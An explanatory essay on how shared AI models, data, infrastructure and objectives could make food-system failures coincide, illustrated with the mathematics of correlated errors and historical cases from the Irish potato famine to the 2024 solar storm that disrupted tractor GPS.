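# Correlated failure risks when AI systems manage food production and distribution

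## What makes failures correlated, and why does it matter for food?

Correlated failure in AI-managed food systems would mean many farms, traders, processors and retailers going wrong at the same time because their decisions rely on the same models, data or suppliers. Some farmers already use machine learning to schedule irrigation and set fertiliser doses. Governments and aid agencies use it to forecast harvests and hunger, and distributors use it to plan routes and stock. Nobody has traced a food crisis to any of these systems. The concern is about a pattern of failure that is older than AI and can be described with simple mathematics.

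Seed companies, fertiliser plants and fuel suppliers provide the inputs that farmers use to grow crops and raise animals. Grain traders buy, store and ship the harvest; mills, slaughterhouses and factories process it; and wholesalers and hauliers carry the food to shops. Something in this chain breaks every day. A lorry misses its delivery slot, a mill's motor burns out, or a farmer sprays a week late and loses part of a field. Shoppers rarely notice because the chain has buffers, such as grain in a silo, an idle shift at another mill, a few spare days in the schedule or a second supplier. Food security, meaning people's reliable access to enough safe and nutritious food, depends heavily on these buffers.

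A buffer in the food system works only while most of the other suppliers can still deliver. Suppose a mill has five suppliers and each fails to deliver in one season out of twenty. If the failures are independent, all five fail together about once in three million seasons. If all five take their planting decisions from one model, and fail exactly when it does, the mill runs out once in twenty seasons, even though each supplier is as reliable as before. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a paper on settings where several firms judge the same applicant, makes this point about rejected applicants. Being able to try another firm protects them far less when the firms share a model. The risk then depends on the probability that every model errs at once, and each model's own error rate can be a poor guide to that probability.

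Failures are correlated when several units fail together more often than they would by chance. The comparison with chance is necessary because, among thousands of farms, some will always have a bad week at the same time.

### Three ways to fail together

Failures come to coincide through a common cause, through a cascade, or because many actors react alike to one signal.

A common cause reaches many units directly. If satellite positioning drops out in sowing week, every tractor that steers by it stops, though no stoppage causes another. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. A port closes, the mill it supplies runs out of wheat, and some days later the bakeries run out of flour. Similar reactions can cause harm without any fault. For example, an agency publishes a forecast of a poor harvest, and forty importers each decide to buy a month early. Each decision is prudent and the forecast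 may be right, but together the orders drain the market and raise the price for whoever buys last.

The remedies differ too. Extra flour at the bakery interrupts a cascade, because the bakery can keep baking while somebody reopens the port. When importers are all buying early, a rush to build up stock makes things worse, because that buying is what pushes up the price.

Thinking about system-wide failure comes largely from finance, where it has centered on cascades, in which one bank's failure topples the next, since scholars studied the bank runs of the 1930s. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that AI adds risks that cascades do not capture. They separate single-model risk, where so many institutions adopt one model that its errors turn up everywhere, from multi-model risk, where institutions run different models that can still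 act alike because they learned from similar data or have a similar design.

Models and data are thus two of the things that food businesses can share. Infrastructure and objectives are two more.

The simplest cause of correlated failure is a shared model, as when ten thousand farms subscribe to one fertiliser service. The sharing can be hard to see when several apps with different names use the same underlying system.

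AI systems that learn from the same data can share blind spots. Many early-warning models for hunger learn mainly from satellite records of rain, soil moisture and vegetation, and they predict hunger caused by drought well but hunger caused by war badly. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence, Digitalization and Data Governance for Food Security and Nutrition* (2026), a background note by the United Nations' High Level Panel of Experts on Food Security and Nutrition (HLPE-FSN), describes a Horn of Africa model that failed entirely to predict the famine in Tigray after fighting broke out there in November 2020. Signals in conflict data had appeared three months before the official classifications registered the crisis. A second team's forecast would have been a weak check on the first if it had relied on the same satellite archive.

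Infrastructure includes positioning satellites, mobile networks and cloud computing. HLPE-FSN considers the concentration of vital food data in a few commercial data centres a risk to resilience, partly because data centres have become targets in recent wars.

Shared objectives are the easiest of the four to overlook. Suppose two supermarket chains use different software, data and cloud providers, but both tell their systems to minimise the cost of unsold food. Both would hold less stock and run short in the same bad week. An audit that looked only for common suppliers would miss this shared risk.

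### Why adding farms does not help

A short calculation shows how much a small correlation between farms' errors matters. Suppose each of N farms misjudges its fertiliser dose by an error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two farms, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they are identical. For the total harvest and the fertiliser market, what matters is the average of all N errors.

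The variance of that average is 1/N² times the sum of the covariances of every farm with every farm, itself included. There are N pairings of a farm with itself, each worth σ², and N(N−1) pairings of two different farms, each worth ρσ². Hence

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{N-1}{N}\,\rho\sigma^2=\sigma^2\left[\frac{1-\rho}{N}+\rho\right].$$

*Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debates between language models, gives the same derivation and adds that the correlation need not be equal for every pair. One can read ρ as the average over all pairs.

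The first term in the bracket shrinks as farms join. The second does not contain N.

Suppose each farm's error has a standard deviation of 20%, which is poor but plausible performance. The table shows the standard deviation of the average error.

| Correlation ρ | 10 farms | 10,000 farms | 1,000,000 farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.01 | 6.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.25 | 11.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
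| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If 10,000 farms each make errors of about 20% and those errors are independent, they almost cancel, and the average is off by 0.2%. If the errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.25, the average is off by about 10%, and a hundred times as many farms would barely reduce that. Even a correlation of 0.01, which nobody would notice in a field trial, makes the average error of 10,000 farms ten times as large as it would be if the errors were independent.

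If the errors follow a bell curve and the common part changes from season to season, then at ρ = 0.25 the 10,000 farms together under-apply by more than 10% in roughly one season out of six. If the errors were independent, a shortfall that large would be fifty standard deviations from the mean and would effectively never happen.

Each error can be split into a part common to all the farms and a part specific to one farm. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) models fertiliser advice this way. As farms are added, the farm-specific part fades in proportion to 1/N, while the common part stays. In the example above, the common part has a standard deviation of 10% and the farm-specific part about 17%. The common part is hard for a farmer to detect because it is the smaller of the two, and because a neighbour on the same service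 gets advice with the same common error.

Equivalently, N sources with correlation ρ are worth N/(1+(N−1)ρ) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, proves that for positive ρ this number never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.25, ten thousand farms offer about as much protection as four independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived similar upper bounds for dependent forecasts in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low".

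The result then depends on ρ, which is unknown for fertiliser advice. Belgaid uses 0.25 and 10,000 farms as illustrative values, and warns that the benchmark scores available for such models are not enough to determine how much of the error is common. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured error correlation in general language models on a task far from farming. They asked 15 openly available models 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated roughly, and collected 2.5 million answers. Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and errors in answers from two different models at 0.591. By the formula, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, and thirty from different models to 1.65.

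Those figures do not apply directly to farms. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared answers to the same question, whereas two farmers asking about different fields are asking different questions, and a model may estimate too high for one and too low for the other. The high correlations are a better guide to cases where everyone asks the same question, such as what the price of maize will be in October or whether the rains will come late. The tested models were also small by 2026 standards.

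The fertiliser example also leaves out diminishing returns. Each extra unit of fertiliser adds less yield than the last, so a dose 10% below the best one usually reduces yield by much less than 10%. Diminishing returns also mean that independent errors reduce total yield, because the overfed fields do not fully make up for the underfed ones. The calculation shows which errors do not cancel out across farms, but not how much food is lost, which depends on the crop, the soil and the farms' share of supply.

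### From the field to the algorithm and back

The monoculture analogy comes from farming, where a region that plants one crop variety risks losing its whole harvest to one pathogen. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, applied it to decision-makers who all rely on the same algorithm. Computer security researchers had long used it for networks in which every machine runs the same software, and two legal scholars had used it for credit scoring, where methods had converged and failed together when the economy declined. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem concerns hiring and holds even without a shock. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, caution against condemning shared algorithms by "a quick analogy with agriculture".

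In 2022 a group of risk researchers and agricultural scientists wrote that they expected commercial growers to depend increasingly on a few machine-learning platforms, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. Large areas of cropland would then have common points of failure that an attacker could exploit. They also warned that if one suite of algorithms irrigates, fertilises and inspects vast fields of a single plant variety, a model error or a badly calibrated sensor could lead to over-fertilisation across all of them, damage the soil's microbes and risk large-scale crop failure. They added that automated systems along the supply chain might interact faster than people can respond, as trading programs have done in stock market "flash crashes".

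The group described scenarios and did not measure how many farms share a platform, how often the shared part fails or how much yield would be lost when it does. Its closest real cases were two ransomware attacks in 2021, on the meat processor JBS and on NEW Cooperative, an American grain business that supplies feed for 11 million animals. The attacks show that criminals can stop a large food company through its computers, but they did not involve an AI model giving many farms the same bad advice.

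The examples also blur the difference between sharing a toolkit and sharing a model. TensorFlow and PyTorch are toolkits for building models, and two fertiliser models built with PyTorch can make quite different errors because their data and design differ. A security hole in PyTorch could expose both models at once, so the worry about attacks is still justified. But the fertiliser accident would require a common model, common training data or common sensors.

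### How far AI runs food systems today

How much of this could happen now depends on how much AI decides. In June 2026, HLPE-FSN set out to report observed uses of AI rather than promised ones. It distinguishes specific-purpose AI, which is built for one task such as predicting yield, from generalist AI, such as language models, which produces text or images on request. The panel found that most proven advances come from specific-purpose tools used within existing physical and institutional systems, typically for irrigation scheduling, yield estimates from satellite images, delivery routing and spoilage prediction. Generalist AI helps mainly as a plain-language interface to data and expertise.

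AI agents, which start tasks and operate other software with little supervision, could one day coordinate logistics, procurement and risk assessment across a supply chain. In June 2026, HLPE-FSN judged that "meaningful deployment remains rare". Many of the existing systems it examined coordinate several AI models but don't work fully independently of people.

Later trade reporting fits that picture on farms but complicates it in food retail and manufacturing. *The first job AI found on farm?* (Morrison, 2026) reported in November that Catalyst Farming, a group of major British farms, uses AI primarily to extract, standardise and analyse data from systems that do not share data with one another. The farmers hope to have a virtual adviser later. *Agentic AI in food boosts decision-making* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026) described in October agents for food retail and manufacturing that can make pricing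 and procurement decisions before a manager has noticed the problem, and that do not necessarily need permission to act. The article establishes what such agents can do, but it is much less clear how many food companies let them do it.

Use of digital farming tools is also uneven. Most were designed for rich countries and large commercial farms, according to HLPE-FSN, and few for smallholders in poorer countries, where many people do not use the mobile internet even where there is coverage. A faulty dosing model would therefore affect large, mechanised farms first. Smallholders and poor city dwellers would be affected, if at all, through prices and imports.

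Forecasting is probably the widest common exposure at present, because a great many users rely on a handful of public systems. The World Food Programme's Hunger Map estimates acute food insecurity in more than 90 countries, and FEWS NET, the main operational famine-warning system, issues outlooks up to eight months ahead. An error in either reaches governments and aid agencies at the same time. People still review forecasts before food is shipped, and they can ask a field officer whether a number looks right. Advice from general-purpose assistants would depend on fewer providers, since very few companies can build the underlying large models, according to HLPE-FSN. If farmers and buyers move from specialised tools to such assistants, more of them will depend on each model.

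## What did past crop failures and food supply crises have in common?

Food supplies have had many correlated failures, none caused by AI. These episodes are the best available evidence on how such failures start, spread and end. In each one, many people relied on the same crop, market or factory, usually for good reasons. The harm ranged from higher pork prices to a million deaths.

### The Irish potato, 1845–1850

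Growers raise potatoes from tubers, so all the plants of one variety are clones. By the early 1840s the Irish poor relied heavily on a variety called the Lumper, which yielded well on poor soil. About two-fifths of Ireland's population ate little besides potatoes, and another two-fifths got at least half of their diet from them. This was a sensible choice for families with very little land. *The Continental Famine*, which covers the same years in the rest of north-western Europe, notes that potatoes gave more calories per hectare than cereals and had regular yields.

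Late blight, a fungus-like disease new to Europe, reached Ireland in the autumn of 1845. Its spores travel on wind and rain. It destroyed roughly a third of that year's potato crop and most of the next year's. The disease eased in 1847, but many families had eaten their seed potatoes and had little to plant. The blight returned in 1848.

The Irish potato epidemic probably had causes beyond the widespread planting of one variety, the Lumper. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) lists it among the epidemics that began when a disease moved into a region where the crop had developed without it. European potatoes of every variety had little resistance. A disease can also destroy a genetically varied population if all its members lack the same defence, as an imported fungus did to American chestnut trees.

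*Ireland's Great Famine* estimates that about one million people died, an eighth of the population, but calls the figure an informed guess because nobody registered deaths at the time. The British government tried imported maize, then public works, then soup kitchens that fed some three million people a day in the summer of 1847, and then closed the kitchens. The paper attributes this partly to a fear among the British elite that too much kindness would keep the Irish from learning a lesson about overpopulation.

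The same potato blight spread across much of Europe in the 1840s. Vanhaute, Paping and Ó Gráda compare Ireland with its neighbours in *The European subsistence crisis of 1845–1850*. Ronsijn and Vanhaute stress in *Between two worlds* that the impact varied widely with local social, economic and political conditions. Belgium lost a much larger share of its potatoes in 1845 than Ireland did, and had tens of thousands of excess deaths. In Ireland the crisis ended through death, emigration and a smaller potato crop. Growers had no effective spray against the disease until the 1880s.

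### American maize, 1970

Hybrid maize seed comes from crossing two inbred lines. To stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves, seed companies used to hire crews every summer to pull off the tassels, which carry the pollen. Plants with a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm make no viable pollen, so companies that used them did not need the crews. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a plant inherits it from its mother. Shike, in *When the Corn Died*, reports that the Texas kind became more popular than other kinds of male sterility because it did not break down in hot weather. Companies adopted it widely from the early 1960s, and by 1970 an estimated 85 to 90% of US maize carried it, according to Bauer, in *The Corn Blight Problem*.

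Farmers could still choose among many corn hybrids with different names and parents, which made the crop look more varied than it was. In the spring of 1970, Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, pointed out that despite the many inbred lines, "the cytoplasm of the American corn crop is essentially uniform".

The gene that stopped the pollen also made plants highly susceptible to a new strain, race T, of southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease that American growers had considered minor. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, traces the strain's discovery to the Philippines in 1961, so there had been a warning. A different fungal disease, yellow leaf blight, was also more severe on plants with the Texas trait, and UW–Madison Plant Pathology's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) draws the same lesson about genetic monoculture from it.

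Race T appeared in scattered fields in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa in 1969. By the time Hooker noticed the symptoms that autumn, growers had already harvested the seed for 1970. The blight was in southern Florida by February 1970 and across most of the Gulf states by June. Moist winds then carried spores into the Corn Belt, and by late August the disease had reached Minnesota and Ontario.

The Department of Agriculture had forecast 83.1 bushels an acre in July, but farmers harvested 71.7. Bauer puts the shortfall at about 700 million bushels, or 15% of the expected crop, including drought damage. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) estimates the loss at 16%, worth about $8 billion today. Shike's article gives a figure of 25%, which is hard to reconcile with the harvest figures.

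Nearly nine corn plants in ten were susceptible, but the country lost about one bushel in seven. Weather explains much of the gap. An epidemic needs a susceptible plant, a virulent strain and warm, damp conditions, and only the susceptible plant was nearly everywhere. Dry weather held the fungus back in the western Corn Belt. *Outlook for Feed* (Clough, 1971), a talk by a Department of Agriculture economist, reported crops 15% below average in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, 30% below in the four main southern producers, and 14% above in the Lake States.

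Traders reacted to the news faster than the fungus spread. *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Doyle, 2001), a chapter first published in 1985, describes how, on 17 August 1970, reports that half the crop might be lost helped push maize trading at the Chicago Board of Trade to a record 193 million bushels in a day. Futures for wheat, oats and soybeans also rose by the daily limit. Within a week, the agriculture secretary had opened the government's maize reserves to calm the market.

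Seed companies went back to pulling tassels and grew extra seed over the winter in Mexico, Hawaii and Argentina. By spring they had enough new seed for only about 23% of the 1971 crop according to Doyle, or about half according to Shike, who includes partially resistant seed. The fungus had survived the winter in the Corn Belt and appeared earlier than the year before. Even so, only about 5% of the acreage in the Corn Belt test area was severely infected, and the national yield set a record. Bauer credits this mostly to a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August. By the 1972 planting season the problem was over.

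Plant scientists still disagree about whether anyone was to blame. *Reconsidering the Lessons* rejects the textbook story of a catastrophic mistake and calls the epidemic an unlucky result of a useful technology. Iowa farmers sued about sixty seed companies at the time, claiming the companies had known of the weakness perhaps as early as 1962. The Philippine report makes it hard to accept that the epidemic was pure bad luck. But a company that had kept its detasseling crews because of one report from Asia would have spent more to produce seed than every competitor, with no benefit for most of a decade.

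The National Academy of Sciences' 1972 report, *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*, looked beyond maize and found that two varieties covered 96% of the land under peas, four covered 72% of the potatoes and nine covered half of the wheat. It concluded that American crops in general were genetically vulnerable, and called for more varieties of each crop to be widely grown, more diversity in breeding material and larger public collections. *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* (1984), by the plant breeder Donald Duvick, reports a survey of his colleagues in which 10% considered vulnerability a serious problem in their own crop and 46% did not. By 1993, as the National Research Council complained, the Department of Agriculture had stopped recording how much land each variety covered, so nobody could repeat the 1972 count.

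### Why one blight led to famine and the other did not

Sidik's *Next Pandemic Could Strike Crops, Not People* points out that more calories were lost in 1970 than in Ireland's famine. The 700 million bushels of maize lost that year, about 18 million tonnes, could have given some 90 million people 2,000 kilocalories a day for a year, but Americans did not starve.

Income accounts for much of the difference. Many Irish labourers worked for the use of a potato patch instead of cash, so the blight destroyed both their food and their wages, and they could not afford oatmeal or maize when prices rose. Most Americans in 1970 earned their living outside farming and could afford higher meat prices.

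They also ate little of the maize themselves. Livestock consumed 75 to 80% of American feed grain, and animals can switch foods. Oats and barley were unusually cheap relative to maize that winter, and Clough expected farmers to feed more of both. *The Wheat Situation* (Askew and Gomme, 1970) reported that higher maize prices had raised wheat prices too, but also that the five main exporting countries held a record 2.6 billion bushels of wheat. Ireland's poorest were already eating the cheapest food available, so they had no cheaper substitute.

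Reserves and reduced exports absorbed more of the loss. Clough expected American feed grain reserves to fall from 48 to about 34 million tons in a year, and maize exports to drop by 100 to 125 million bushels from 616 million, which passed part of the shortage to foreign customers. Ireland also kept exporting grain in the autumn and winter of 1846. Its maize imports in 1847 were several times larger than those exports, but they arrived after the worst months had begun. The United States had spare grain and a government willing to release it, while Irish grain went to whoever could pay.

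American companies replaced the seed in about two seasons. They could go back to ordinary cytoplasm, which still worked and needed only labour. Maize also multiplies quickly, since one plant produces hundreds of kernels, whereas a potato grower must keep back roughly a tenth of each crop to plant the next. Irish growers also had no resistant variety to multiply.

Pig farmers, and maize growers whose fields had failed, bore much of the cost that the American buffers spared shoppers. In January 1970 a farmer could buy 23.5 bushels of maize for the price of 100 pounds of live hog, and a year later only 10.7.

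### Bananas

Edible bananas are seedless, and growers multiply them from shoots, so a plantation is usually a single clone. For the first half of the twentieth century the export trade relied on the Gros Michel, whose thick skin and large bunches let it survive a sea voyage without packing. Panama disease, caused by a soil fungus that enters through the roots and blocks the plant's water supply, spread through Central America and the Caribbean in infected shoots, soil and water. No fungicide cures it, and the fungus can persist in the ground for decades. Fruit companies abandoned infected plantations and cleared new land. The disease had ruined some 40,000 hectares or more by about 1960, when the companies were turning to the Cavendish, a resistant variety that bruises so easily that they had to start shipping it in boxes.

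Importers kept their shops supplied throughout. The disease's slow spread acted as a buffer because it left time to move and then to rebuild the trade around another plant. According to the National Research Council, a new strain of a soil-borne fungus may stay in one locality for decades if seed does not carry it, while wind-borne strains soon overcome a variety protected by a single gene.

Growers replaced the Gros Michel banana with another clone, the Cavendish, which now makes up about half of the world's banana harvest and nearly all its exports. Tropical Race 4, a fungal strain that kills the Cavendish, spread through South-East Asia from the 1990s and reached Mozambique by 2013 and Colombia by 2019. By switching together, growers solved the original problem but became dependent on a single clone again, and this time no commercially equal variety is ready to replace it.

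### Export bans and panic buying

Trade normally buffers food supplies because a good harvest in one region makes up for a bad one elsewhere. Bernard de Raymond, Alpha and colleagues (2021), in *Systemic risk and food security*, warn that this buffer fails when distant regions have poor harvests at the same time, as maize producers did in the El Niño year of 1983. In 2007–08 it failed instead because governments withheld grain from trade.

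By 2007, grain stocks were low because the world had consumed more than it grew for several years. Drought in Australia, expensive oil and demand for biofuel pushed prices up, though economists still dispute how much speculators added. The rice harvest was good, but India restricted its exports in October 2007 to protect its own consumers, and Vietnam, Egypt and others followed. The Philippines, then the largest rice importer, rushed to buy and received offers above $1,000 a tonne. The export price of rice roughly tripled between late 2007 and the spring of 2008.

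A short calculation shows how protection multiplies a shock. Suppose a poor harvest leaves the world short by a fraction s of its normal supply. Let e be the fraction of supply that consumers save and farmers add when the price rises by 100%, for small changes in proportion. If governments shield a share θ of the world market from the higher price, nobody in that share eats less or grows more, and the rest must make the whole adjustment:

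$$\frac{\Delta p}{p}\approx\frac{s}{(1-\theta)\,e}$$

In an illustrative case with a 2% shortage and a price elasticity (e) of 0.2, the world price rises by 10% if no one is shielded from the increase, 20% if half the market is, and 50% if four-fifths is.

*Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* (Martin and Anderson, 2012) estimates that about 45% of the rise in the world rice price in 2006–08, and almost 30% of the rise in wheat, came from governments changing trade barriers to shield their own markets. Importers that cut tariffs pushed up the world price, as did exporters that banned sales. Governments were protecting their consumers from price rises that other governments' protection made worse, and countries too poor to do the same paid the most.

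Japan ended the 2008 rice panic without delivering the rice it offered. It had large stocks of imported rice that trade rules discouraged it from selling. That spring, it announced that it was prepared to release some to the Philippines, and prices began to fall. The offer was enough because a rice shortage had not caused the panic. The effect on hunger is harder to establish. Paulus, Obersteiner and Ranger (2025), in *Getting into the doughnut*, cite a record of more than one billion hungry people in 2009, but the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has since revised its method, and its newer estimates show a much milder effect.

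The crisis of 2010–11 began when drought and fire cut Russia's grain harvest by more than a third. The government banned grain exports in August 2010, and wheat prices roughly doubled between June 2010 and February 2011. Rice had better stocks and no comparable wave of export bans, and its price stayed fairly stable. Russia lifted its ban in July 2011, with a better harvest on the way.

### Meat plants and infant formula

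Food processing can be uniform even when crops are not. In the United States, four companies slaughter about 85% of grain-fed cattle, mostly in very large plants because these are cheaper to run. In April 2020, COVID-19 spread among workers on cold, crowded production lines, and plants closed. One of them, a pork plant in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, had handled 4 to 5% of the country's pigs. By the end of the month, daily pig and cattle slaughter was roughly 40% lower than a year earlier.

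The plant closures affected both farms and shops. Pigs outgrew their barns, and farmers had to kill healthy animals. Wholesale beef prices more than doubled, and some supermarkets limited purchases. Cold stores, other meats and the remaining plants kept people fed, and with protective screens and spaced-out shifts, slaughter was close to normal by late June. Because slaughter was concentrated in large plants, each closure removed more capacity, but the closures coincided because the plants had similar working conditions, and smaller plants with the same layout closed too.

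A single failure was enough to cause the infant formula shortage of 2022. Abbott, which made about 40% of American formula, recalled products and shut its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, in February after bacterial contamination. Public policy had helped concentrate the market. The federal nutrition programme for mothers and small children pays for about half the formula sold, and each state gives one manufacturer the contract in return for large rebates that let the programme serve more families. Tariffs and labelling rules kept most foreign formula out.

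By May shops were out of stock of more than 40% of formula products. The government flew in supplies from Europe and relaxed its import rules. The plant reopened in June, but a flood stopped it again, and stocks took most of the year to recover. The tonnage was small compared with the maize lost in 1970, but babies cannot replace formula with a food such as barley, and some infants with allergies or metabolic disorders could tolerate only one or two products.

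### What carries over to AI, and what does not

In most of these cases, uniformity came from individually reasonable decisions. *Agricultural Diversity Across Scales* (Casellas Connors, 2019) describes several pressures that still make farming more uniform. Insurance and global markets let farms specialise in whatever yields most, and processors buy only a few varieties because they want consistent supplies. A fertiliser model that outperforms its rivals would spread for similar reasons, and farms that declined it would look inefficient until it failed.

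Variety in names can also mislead, as it did with maize hybrids. American farmers planted many different hybrids in 1969, but few people asked which cytoplasm those hybrids contained. Farm software sold under different brands may likewise share a model or training data, and there is no public count of the models or datasets in use.

Planting a single crop variety over a large area favours any pathogen strain that can attack it, so uniformity helps to produce the threat. This is only partly true of AI systems. Criminals look for widely used systems to attack, but ordinary model errors do not adapt to wide use in this way. The comparison therefore fits cyberattacks on food companies better than it fits bad advice from a model.

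The greatest difference is speed.

| Case | Time to spread | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gros Michel banana | about half a century | a change of variety over about a decade |
| US maize, 1970 | February to August | about two seasons |
| Rice, 2007–08 | about six months | a few months |
| US meat plants, 2020 | about a month | about two months |
| Faulty software update | minutes | hours, if nothing else is damaged |

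The blight of 1970 took half a year to spread from Florida to Minnesota, but it still caught people unprepared. According to Doyle, Corn Belt farmers had already planted and were largely unaware that it was coming, and on 1 August the Department of Agriculture was still predicting a record crop. A software fault can spread too fast for any warning to help. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines had to be repaired by hand, and some airlines needed days to recover.

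A supplier can restore an older version of a model far faster than seed companies could restore ordinary cytoplasm, provided that the older version still exists and somebody has noticed the fault. Noticing it may take longest, because a nitrogen dose that is 10% too low may show up only in the yield, whereas blight leaves brown lesions on the leaves. If the supplier finds the error in April, it can correct the advice in an afternoon and most farmers can still apply the missing nitrogen, but a correction made at harvest will help only next year's crop.

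## What happens when many farms depend on the same model or signal?

A fault in a shared farming tool can spread only to farms that use the tool, and in the United States that depends mostly on farm size. In 2023, 70% of large crop farms and 52% of midsize ones used machinery that steers itself by satellite, according to USDA's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*. Informa Markets' *USDA*, a trade summary of the same figures, puts the share at 9% for small farms. Bueno (2024), in *Two-thirds of U.S. large crop farms adopt precision agriculture*, reports that 45% of large farms use variable-rate equipment, which changes the dose of fertiliser, seed or lime as the machine crosses the field.

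Adoption is much lower when small farms count equally. USDA's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) reports that only 22% of American farms used any precision agriculture in 2025. The category is broad, running from satellite steering to robotic milking. The share was down from 27% in 2023, though the survey looks noisy, since New Jersey's figure fell from 27% to 9%. The survey counts almost any place that sells $1,000 of produce a year as a farm. Area matters more for the food supply, and satellite steering covers about 72% of the planted area.

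Fewer farmers take advice from AI, and surveys disagree about how many. Burnette (2026), in *AI Use Grows Among Farmers, but Trust Remains Low*, reports that 23% of North American farmers use generative AI for farm tasks. AG Information Network of the West's *Farmers Are Using AI* (2026) gives 14%, with another 11% unsure whether they use it, which is understandable because a farmer may not know whether a dealer's software uses AI. More farmers use general-purpose assistants than the AI in farm platforms, according to AgWired's *MorganMyers Surveys AI Use on the Farm* (2026). Valley News Today's *Survey shows farmers split on AI use in the fields* reports from the same survey that 40% use AI for crop planning or planting decisions, presumably 40% of AI users.

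Good figures on who supplies these tools are scarce. USDA asks farmers whether they use a practice but not whose product they bought. By commonly cited estimates, John Deere sells more than half of the large tractors and combine harvesters in the United States, but I know of no comparable count for farm software.

Dealers who sell seed, fertiliser and pesticides also matter, because they spread much of the fertiliser themselves. The *2025 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025) covered 93 dealers serving field crops, who spread 78% of the fertiliser they sold. Of the dealers that spread fertiliser, 84% offered to vary the rate within a field. The share of respondents working for a company with six or more shops rose from 36% in 2005 to well over half in 2025.

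### The solar storm of May 2024

The best-documented case of many farms losing a shared input at once involved satellite positioning, not AI. On 10 May 2024, the strongest geomagnetic storm in twenty years reached Earth while American farmers were planting maize. Charged particles from space stripped electrons from atoms in the upper atmosphere, and the extra electrons distorted the satellite signals passing through. Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* describes a study that found GPS position errors of up to 10 metres. The worst disruption lasted about six hours, and conditions stayed unsettled for up to two days.

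Many farmers stopped planting when the Gannon solar storm knocked out their tractors' GPS. 404 Media's *Solar Storm Knocks Out Farmers' Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season* quotes a Nebraskan who described tractors shut down at the ends of the fields. Many farmers suspected a mechanical fault until they talked to friends, according to MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars*. Government forecasters had warned airlines and power companies but did not know how exposed farms were. One Minnesota grower told MPR News that her planter had no switch for manual operation.

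Other farmers kept planting that evening, probably because their correction signals were different. Ordinary satellite positioning is off by a few metres, while maize rows are usually 76 centimetres apart, so a correction service keeps a receiver at a spot whose exact position it knows. The service compares that position with the one the satellites give and sends the error to nearby tractors, which subtract it from their own readings.

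This works because the tractor and the station receive signals through nearly the same part of the atmosphere and so make nearly the same error. If each error has standard deviation σ and the two have correlation ρ, the error left after subtraction has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

Suppose σ, the typical error in both the station's and the tractor's position, is 3 metres. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9999, correction leaves an error of about 4 centimetres, which is good enough for planting. A correlation of 0.99 leaves 42 centimetres, more than half the distance between rows. A correction service therefore needs highly correlated errors, although such errors are dangerous when farmers rely on one another's harvests to make up for their own losses. The storm made the upper atmosphere patchy, so the station's error was no longer a good guide to the tractor's.

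Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA*, relay reports that the worst-affected services were WAAS, a free satellite-based service that the US aviation authority built for aircraft, and radio services that broadcast from a single tower. Paid satellite services and networks of many ground stations held up better, though the evidence on networks is anecdotal. Networks may have done better partly because they can estimate how the error changes from place to place, which a single tower cannot.

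In April 2023 a communications satellite over the Asia-Pacific region failed, and many farmers in Australia and New Zealand lost the GPS corrections it relayed just as they were sowing.

### What four hours cost

Nobody recorded how many acres went unplanted on 10 May, so Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, and his colleagues based their estimate of the loss on one representative farm in each state. They assumed a planter 12 to 16 rows wide, which covers 15.9 to 21.2 acres an hour, so four lost hours would leave 64 to 85 acres unplanted. Because rain had already put many farms behind, they also assumed that the farm had no spare capacity and would plant those acres one, two or three weeks late.

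According to the yield table used for this estimate, maize planted in the week of the storm can reach 98% of its potential yield, but this falls to 94% after a one-week delay, 84% after two weeks and 74% after three. At Illinois's average yield of 203 bushels an acre and a price of $4 a bushel, a three-week delay costs the farm between $12,000 and $17,000.

Press accounts tend to omit the conditions behind the loss estimate. In Kansas State University's *K-State agricultural economist appointed to Space Weather Advisory Group to White House* (2025), Griffin gives about $17,000 as the average loss of the affected farms and says, "It's not catastrophic, but they'll miss it." In the calculation, $17,000 is the loss for an Illinois farm with the larger planter and the longest delay. The same farm would lose about $2,800 if it caught up within a week. Griffin and colleagues also mention Illinois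 research that implies a penalty of 10 percentage points for planting at the end of May, compared with 24 in their table. That would reduce the worst-case loss to between $5,000 and $7,000.

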